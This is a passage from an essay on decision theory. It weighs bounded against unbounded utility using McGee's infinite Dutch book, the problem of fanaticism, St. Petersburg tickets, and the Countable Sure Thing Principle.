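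But nobody in this story faces a sure loss. Each person has taken a good bet and has no reason to regret it. Only the group's total utility is certain to fall, and none of them has to care about that total. An impartial benefactor who added up everyone's utility would care about it, but her own utility would then be unbounded, because she would have infinitely many people to help. The story shows that a bookmaker with enough customers can make a certain profit from people who all bet sensibly, but not that he can impose a sure loss on one person with bounded utility, as he does on McGee's agent.

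### Payoffs that never arrive

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Krishnaswami argued about whether a limit on utility would help even that one person. Yudkowsky reasoned that the value of taking all the bets isn't the limit of the values of taking the first N, so he saw no reason why the rational choice in the infinite case should be the limit of the rational choices in the finite ones. An agent could keep her unbounded utility, take some huge finite number of bets and do very well.

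Krishnaswami replied that this missed the purpose of requiring expectations to add up, which is to ensure that someone who chooses by expected value chooses the best course of action. Yudkowsky could have any utility function, but if it violated this requirement, he couldn't use ordinary decision theory with it. Krishnaswami also thought that if rational agents can fall for a Dutch book, the Dutch book argument for the rules of probability fails. That conclusion is too strong, because the package premise still holds for finitely many bets, which is all the argument for the basic rules requires.

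Yudkowsky then described a trap for agents with bounded utilities. Suppose an agent's utility can't exceed 1. She has a prize worth 0.50, and a trader offers to replace it with one worth 0.75, delivered tomorrow. The next day he offers to replace that with one worth 0.875, delivered the day after, and so on. Each swap is an improvement, but if she always accepts, she never gets anything.

Krishnaswami's answer was that the agent should also value later rewards less. Suppose she discounts them by 1% for each day after day 1. The prize on day 1 is worth 0.50 to her, and the prizes on days 5, 6 and 7 are worth about 0.931, 0.936 and 0.934, so she should cash in on day 6. The trader can't keep her waiting forever by raising his offers, because her utility is bounded and even the largest prize he could promise is worth less to her with each day she waits. This works, but it adds a second restriction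 to her values and doesn't help someone who doesn't mind when she gets her prize.

A limit on utility stops McGee's bookmaker but not the trader because the two cases differ at infinity. In McGee's case, the agent's total converges to −1 however the coin lands, and she also gets −1 if she takes all the bets. Only her expected utility jumps between finitely many bets and all of them, and bounded utility prevents that.

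The trader's case involves no chance. The plans to cash in on day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on have utilities that approach 1, but their limit, the plan never to cash in, has utility 0. The bounded convergence theorem doesn't apply because the utility itself jumps at the limit, and the theorem assumes that the totals approach the utility of the complete plan. Eve's apple has the same structure, since the totals approach 1 but the complete plan has utility −9.

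Krishnaswami was right that a limit on utility makes expectations add up, but it doesn't guarantee a best plan. If unbounded utility is irrational because it can leave an agent without a best plan, then so is bounded utility.

Paul Bartha, John Barker and Alan Hájek (2014) use the term "discontinuity at infinity" for the family of problems in which a series of ever better choices converges on one that is much worse than the series suggests. They compare this to circular preferences, and McGee's bets illustrate the comparison. Suppose the agent already holds all the bets, for a sure loss of 1. She would pay 1 to exchange them for bet 1 alone, because this raises her expected utility from −1 to 0 even after the fee. She then adds bet 2, bet 3 and so on, until she holds all the bets again and has a sure loss of 2.

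They also ask whether Eve could escape by predicting her own behavior. Suppose she estimates how likely she is to take each piece, given that she has taken all the earlier ones, and revises these estimates as she deliberates. If the estimates leave no chance that she will take every piece, each piece looks safe and she becomes more inclined to take it. If they leave some chance, then far enough along the list she will be nearly certain to take all the rest, so she becomes less inclined to take those later pieces. Her estimates settle only when every one of them is 0 or 1. Unfortunately, they can settle with her certain that she will take every piece.

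Bartha, Barker and Hájek conclude that money pump arguments are invalid if binding and solutions like this one fail. Eve can go around in a circle just as someone with circular preferences can, although nothing seems wrong with wanting to eat apple and to stay in Eden.

### Doubting that the bookmaker can pay

The argument assumes that the agent trusts the bookmaker to pay. A sensible person might think that the more he promises, the less likely he is to pay. Suppose she is sure he can pay the prize of 4 on toss 1, thinks there is an even chance he can pay the prize of 12 on toss 2, and halves that probability again for each later prize. The expected values of the first three prizes are then 2, 1½ and 1, so she takes bet 1 and refuses to exchange its prize for the next one.

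Her doubts protect her only if they grow quickly enough as the prizes get larger. If her confidence that he can pay a prize of size A falls only as fast as 1/√A, he can offer 4ᴺ(N+1)² on toss N, and the prizes are again worth 2, 3, 4 and so on. She is safe from every such series only if her confidence multiplied by the size of the prize stays below some fixed limit.

Replying to a reader under *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, the essayist granted that this sort of doubt seems to work, but thought it required "a very strange universal prior that penalizes big things and large numbers". A universal prior assigns probabilities before any evidence is seen, usually giving more probability to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can describe. Under such a prior, probabilities don't fall fast enough as the numbers grow, because adding a few symbols to a description of a large number can make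 it describe a vastly larger one while reducing the probability by only a modest factor.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved a general result about this. If an agent's hypotheses include all computable functions and her utility is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The proof needs some further assumptions, one of which de Blanc concedes may not be plausible. As a defense of McGee, the result is almost too strong. If every policy has an undefined expected utility, the agent can't use the comparison of expected utilities to call even bet 1 favorable, and the Dutch book never gets started. She has a worse problem than losing 1.

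She could avoid it by ruling out some hypotheses entirely. In an online thread, *Why should I not attach a probability of zero to the claim*, one contributor proposes assigning probability 1/4ᴺ to the claim that someone can grant 2ᴺ units of utility. The claim that someone can grant unlimited utility then gets probability zero. Another contributor objects that no finite amount of evidence could change that, even if physicists found a well-supported theory that implied the claim. The first is happy to accept this, arguing that a promise's enormous size makes it less credible, and notes that we can't avoid zero probabilities, since a dart has probability zero of hitting any exact point.

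A harder problem for this defense is that the amount of doubt an agent needs depends on what she values. An agent who values each planet at one unit is safe, as before, if she gives probability 1/2ⁿ to there being exactly n planets. Suppose a friend has the same evidence and the same probabilities but values n planets at 3ⁿ units. The most a bookmaker could give the friend if there are n planets is worth 1.5ⁿ in expectation, which grows without limit. To be safe, the friend would have to give less probability to large numbers of planets on the same evidence, purely because she values them more.

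## The case for bounded utility and the problem of fanaticism

Someone with unbounded utility will sometimes give up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, describes two charities. One is certain to save a life. The other has a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives and otherwise saves nobody. The second charity saves ten lives in expectation, so a donor who maximizes expected utility and values every life equally must choose it, even though this almost certainly means saving nobody instead of one person.

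Fanaticism is the view that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, however tiny, some greater good is better at that probability than the first good is for certain. A fanatic who maximizes expected utility must have unbounded utility. Suppose some good is worth 1 unit to her. If she prefers a one-in-a-million chance of a greater good, that greater good must be worth more than a million units. As the probability shrinks, the required value grows without limit. Conversely, if her utility has no upper limit, some prize is always large enough to make up for the small chance of getting it. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, call fanatical theories "reckless" and point out this equivalence. McGee's bets therefore work against every such fanatic who trusts the bookmaker to pay.

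### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

People who don't maximize expected utility can become fanatics too. In a story by Beckstead and Thomas, someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by another 0.1%.

| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
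|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.368 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks well worth taking, but anyone who takes all 50,000 will almost certainly die at once. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of risky choice is reckless, timid or non-transitive, and that all three are unattractive. A reckless theory ranks the last ticket above the first. On a timid theory, at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slightly lower chance. On a non-transitive theory, each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

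Bounded utility makes an agent timid. Suppose one year is worth half the maximum utility to her, and each tenfold increase in years closes half the remaining gap to the maximum. She accepts eight trades, which give her a 99.2% chance of 100 million years, but refuses a ninth that would give her a 99.1% chance of a billion.

A fanatic can defend taking all the trades because the last ticket might still win. If she values every year equally, she thinks the ticket is worth about 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ years, so she has done extremely well by her own standards, and her critics can only appeal to the intuition that she hasn't. McGee's finite packages are long shots too, but his complete package loses in every case, so showing that she has done badly by accepting it doesn't require an intuition. McGee's case is less realistic, however. The devil's prizes are as fantastic as the bookmaker's, but the devil could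 make 50,000 trades in five weeks at one per minute, whereas the bookmaker needs infinitely many.

### Lin's two tickets

In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe a trap with only two choices. Lin values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg game. Someone will flip a coin until it lands heads and pay her $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. If the prizes stopped after n flips, the ticket would be worth n dollars to her, because each possible prize adds one dollar (½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and so on). The full ticket is better than every shortened version, so she values it above any finite sum, even though it is certain to pay a finite sum.

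She holds ticket A. A stranger in Long Beach offers her $100 and ticket B, which is for the same game with a different coin, in exchange for ticket A. The round trip costs $50.

| Lin's plan | What she ends up with |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | Ticket A |
| Go and trade | Ticket B plus $50 |
| Go but keep ticket A | Ticket A minus $50 |

Before she leaves, she has no reason to prefer one ticket to the other, so B plus $50 looks better than A. (If she did prefer A, we could tell the story with the tickets reversed.) On the stranger's porch, she reads that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth flip, so B is worth $16. Trading would give her $116, but she still values A above any finite sum, so she keeps A and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever B was worth, so her choices are certain to leave her worse off than if she had stayed home.

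Lin could avoid this loss by predicting that she won't trade. But Russell and Isaacs describe a variant in which predicting her own choice leads her to lose money. The stranger will visit Lin, tell her what A is worth, and offer her B in exchange for A and $100. She can pay $50 to keep him away. She knows that once she learned A's value she would make the trade, which would leave her with B minus $100. She therefore pays the $50, although she could have let him come, refused the trade, and kept A for free.

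McGee's agent has an excuse that Lin lacks, because no package of bets is best when the agent chooses among all of them at once. Lin has only three plans. By her own initial ranking, going and trading is best, staying at home is second, and going but keeping A, which is what she ends up doing, is worst.

Russell and Isaacs suggest that the cases differ because every strategy in McGee's puzzle is dominated by another, whereas nothing dominates Lin's option of staying at home. This isn't quite right about McGee's bets, because every package of them loses in at least one case, so none dominates refusing them all. The difference is that McGee's agent has no option with the highest expected utility.

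Lin could still blame her inability to commit to trading. Arntzenius and colleagues give this excuse for two friends with a similar pair of tickets. Russell and Isaacs reply that the excuse does not depend on infinity. If we accept it, we also lose one of the main arguments for ordinary expected utility theory.

### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

That argument concerns Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Suppose we divide the possibilities into finitely many cases. Under this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given each case, and better given at least one, then it is better overall. For example, someone who would rather take the train if it rains, and also if it doesn't, should take the train. The Countable Sure Thing Principle extends this rule to countably many cases, each with a probability above zero.

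Lin violates the extended rule. She prefers B given any particular result for A's coin, and she prefers A given any particular result for B's coin, so the rule would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

A standard reason to accept Savage's finite rule is that people who violate it can end up following dominated plans, as Lin does. They may also pay to avoid free information, or reject advice from a friend who shares their values and initial beliefs but knows more. Likewise, before the trip, Lin would rather commit herself to trading than let her choice depend on what B is worth, and she would ignore a friend who had seen B's result and told her to keep A. Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who accepts the finite rule for these reasons has nearly the same reasons to accept the countable one.

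This is a stronger argument for bounded utility than McGee's because it doesn't assume that infinitely many good bets must form a good package, and nobody has to make infinitely many choices. It does require a ticket with infinitely many possible prizes, but if utility is unbounded, there are outcomes worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on to use as prizes.

Even so, Russell and Isaacs don't think the principle strictly requires bounded utilities. Their example is Maggie, who considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, and the park better than staying at home. She compares plans by their chance of the aquarium and uses the chance of the park only to break ties. She obeys the principle, but ordinary numbers can't represent her preferences, since any chance of the aquarium, however small, outweighs the park.

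The principle forbids an endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline. Russell and Isaacs call this restriction "Limitedness". Although all the outcomes McGee's agent considers have finite utilities, there is no upper limit, so she can always find one twice as good as the last. She must therefore either accept a limit or violate the principle.

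### What a limit costs

In a passage that Russell and Isaacs quote, McGee himself called it "altogether unreasonable to suppose that our utility scale ought to be bounded". If it were bounded, he argued, there would have to be some future date after which a thousand years of utter happiness would be worth less than a Snickers bar today. This passage counts against Yudkowsky's reading of the paper as an argument that rational agents must have bounded utilities.

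Arntzenius and colleagues describe Methuselah, who would give up a certain dollar for any chance, however small, of living longer, provided the number of extra years is large enough. For a one-in-a-million chance, those years must be worth more than a million times as much to him as the dollar, so his utility has no upper limit. His preferences seem perfectly coherent. If he valued no lifespan at more than a billion times a dollar, he would have to prefer the dollar to a one-in-two-billion chance of extra life, however many years it offered. Russell and Isaacs agree that his preferences seem fine, but a St. Petersburg lottery over lifespans would give him Lin's problems, and they admit that they don't know what to think.

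A limit also makes people extremely cautious when the possible gains are very large. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a fair coin. One gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years already brings someone close enough to the limit, they must choose the first bet to avoid an even chance of one more hour of misery. Goodsell's *Unbounded Utility* (2023) gives a version in which a chance of a chocolate bar outweighs an equal chance of saving a vast number of lives, because so many other people are already safe.

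If utility has a lower limit and the suffering of 10¹⁰ people is already close to it, an even chance that 10⁸⁰ people suffer instead matters less than an even chance that one person has an extra enjoyable day. Without a lower limit, however, an agent can refuse a series of bets that together guarantee a gain.

Timid agents must also let their choices depend on events they can't affect. Suppose someone would rather be certain that a million happy people exist than accept a 99.9% chance of any larger number. She can choose between two projects, whose results depend on the same lottery. The first creates a billion happy people in 99.9% of cases, and the second creates a million in the remaining 0.1%. The first is obviously better. But then she learns that a distant planet will have a million happy people in exactly the 99.9% of cases where the first project would succeed. Counting everyone,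 the first project gives a 99.9% chance of 1,001 million people, and the second guarantees a million. She must therefore choose the second, although neither project affects the distant planet.

This objection assumes that we should ignore uncertainty about distant events we can't affect. However, *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains that this rule can't hold in every case if we also accept that raising the chance of better outcomes is an improvement. Suppose someone flips a penny once and a dime until it lands heads, which happens on flip n. Under one plan, Earth and a distant planet each get 2ⁿ happy lives. Under the other, the penny decides which planet gets one life, and the other planet gets 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. Each planet's prospects are worse under the second plan, since a half chance of two lives becomes a half chance of one, a quarter chance of four becomes a quarter chance of three,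 and so on. Yet both plans always produce 2ⁿ⁺¹ lives in total. People with unbounded utility therefore need exceptions to the rule too, although only for prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes.

A limit on utility matches how some people think about value. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes imagining an ideal world and finding that each further improvement seems to matter less, as if approaching an optimum. A commenter replies that someone close to the maximum would have to care less and less about every new thing. Beckstead and Thomas are also skeptical. They argue that boredom might reduce the value of extra years to one person, but it gives no reason to think that saving another life matters less when many others are safe.

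### Whether a limit avoids fanaticism

If utility has a limit, a certain good is sometimes better than a sufficiently small chance of any prize, however large. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that this covers only a special case, because in most real choices nothing is certain. For example, someone might choose between watching television for an hour, which would make their life slightly better whoever wins an election, and voting, which would slightly raise a candidate's already substantial chance of winning. To rule out fanaticism in such choices, there must be some improvement and some small probability such that getting the improvement for certain is always better than shifting that much probability, or less, from a worse outcome to a better one.

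Tarsney proves that no one can follow such a rule while accepting three weak principles: every outcome could be better, getting a better outcome for certain is preferable to getting a worse one for certain, and preferences never run in a circle.

Suppose someone always prefers a certain extra year of life to a 1 in 1,000 chance of any larger gain. She is sure to live another 1,001 years. A machine will draw one of 1,000 numbered balls, and she accepts a deal that adds a year whatever happens but takes away 1,001 years if the machine draws ball 1. She accepts the same deal for ball 2, and so on up to ball 1,000. Whichever ball the machine draws, she gains 1,000 years and loses 1,001, which leaves her with a certain 1,000 years instead of 1,001. Like McGee's agent, she has taken a sure loss of 1, but after only 1,000 deals.

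An agent with bounded utility can accept all three principles, so she can't follow the rule. Suppose her utility can't exceed 100. She has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would leave her at 0, and otherwise she will end up at 99.9999. An improvement worth 1 unit after the disaster is worth at most 0.0001 otherwise, so getting it for certain adds at most about 0.0011 to her expected utility. Lowering the chance of disaster by 1 in 50,000 adds about 0.002, so she prefers that. A limit on utility still protects her from McGee's bookmaker, but it is a poor way to avoid fanaticism in general.

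A limit on utility also does not help people who are unsure whether to adopt one. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if such people handle moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility across moral theories, any confidence in a reckless theory makes them reckless. Calvin Baker's *Expected choiceworthiness and fanaticism* (2024), which PhilArchive lists among the works that cite McGee, is about this problem.

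### Keeping unbounded utility

Goodsell keeps unbounded utility and rejects the Countable Sure Thing Principle. *Decision Theory Unbound*, the central chapter of this dissertation, published in *Noûs* in 2024, motivates the rejection with two St. Petersburg tickets on the same sequence of coin tosses. Each pays 2ⁿ if the first tails comes on the nth toss it counts, but one starts counting at the first toss and the other at the second. They offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they should be equally good. Now suppose we learn that, after the first toss, it took n more tosses to get tails. The ticket that ignores the first toss pays 2ⁿ. The ticket that counts it pays either 2 or 2ⁿ⁺¹ with equal probability, for an average of 2ⁿ + 1. The ticket that counts the first toss is therefore better whatever n is, so the principle implies that it is better overall.

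Goodsell's theory keeps the finite Sure Thing Principle and the rule that equal probabilities of equal outcomes are equally good, and Goodsell proves that the theory is consistent. Each of McGee's bets is still worth 1 under this theory, and together they are still a sure loss. The agent's preferences are therefore consistent, but she still loses money in Long Beach. Anyone who adopts the theory must explain why Lin's loss doesn't count against her preferences when similar losses count against people who violate the finite principle.

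Another approach is to ignore very small probabilities. The simplest version, which ignores every very improbable outcome, makes little sense because we can divide any likely outcome into a trillion slightly different ones, each too improbable to count. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider "tail discounting", which ignores only the best and worst outcomes of each prospect, up to some small total probability, except to break ties.

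With a threshold of one in a million, the agent refuses McGee's bet 20 because she ignores the possible win, which has a chance of 1 in 1,048,576, but not the possible loss, which is twice as likely. She therefore avoids the sure loss, but the bookmaker can skip the first 20 bets. From bet 21 on, the agent ignores both the win and the loss, and the tiebreaker favors every bet. If she takes them all, she can't gain anything, and she loses 22,020,096 if the first tails comes on toss 20. The threshold also makes her prefer saving one person with a probability just above it to saving 10⁸⁰ people with a probability just below it.

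Someone could instead accept circular preferences. Tarsney points out that if she ignores only differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵, any circle in her preferences has at least 10¹⁵ steps, so exploiting her would take a very long time. But Tarsney still considers the circularity a serious drawback.

Tarsney would rather let people have no preference between some options. In the example with the balls, the agent might start with only the obvious preference for 1,001 certain years over 1,000. Whenever she accepts a deal, she commits herself to treating the new position as at least as good as the old one. After 999 deals, these commitments require her to refuse the last deal, because it would leave her with something worse than what she started with. This saves her from the sure loss, though the only reason Tarsney offers for preferring this policy to fanaticism is that fanaticism is counterintuitive.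 The policy also wouldn't stop McGee's bookmaker. It would allow her to refuse any of his bets but never require her to, because he has no last bet.
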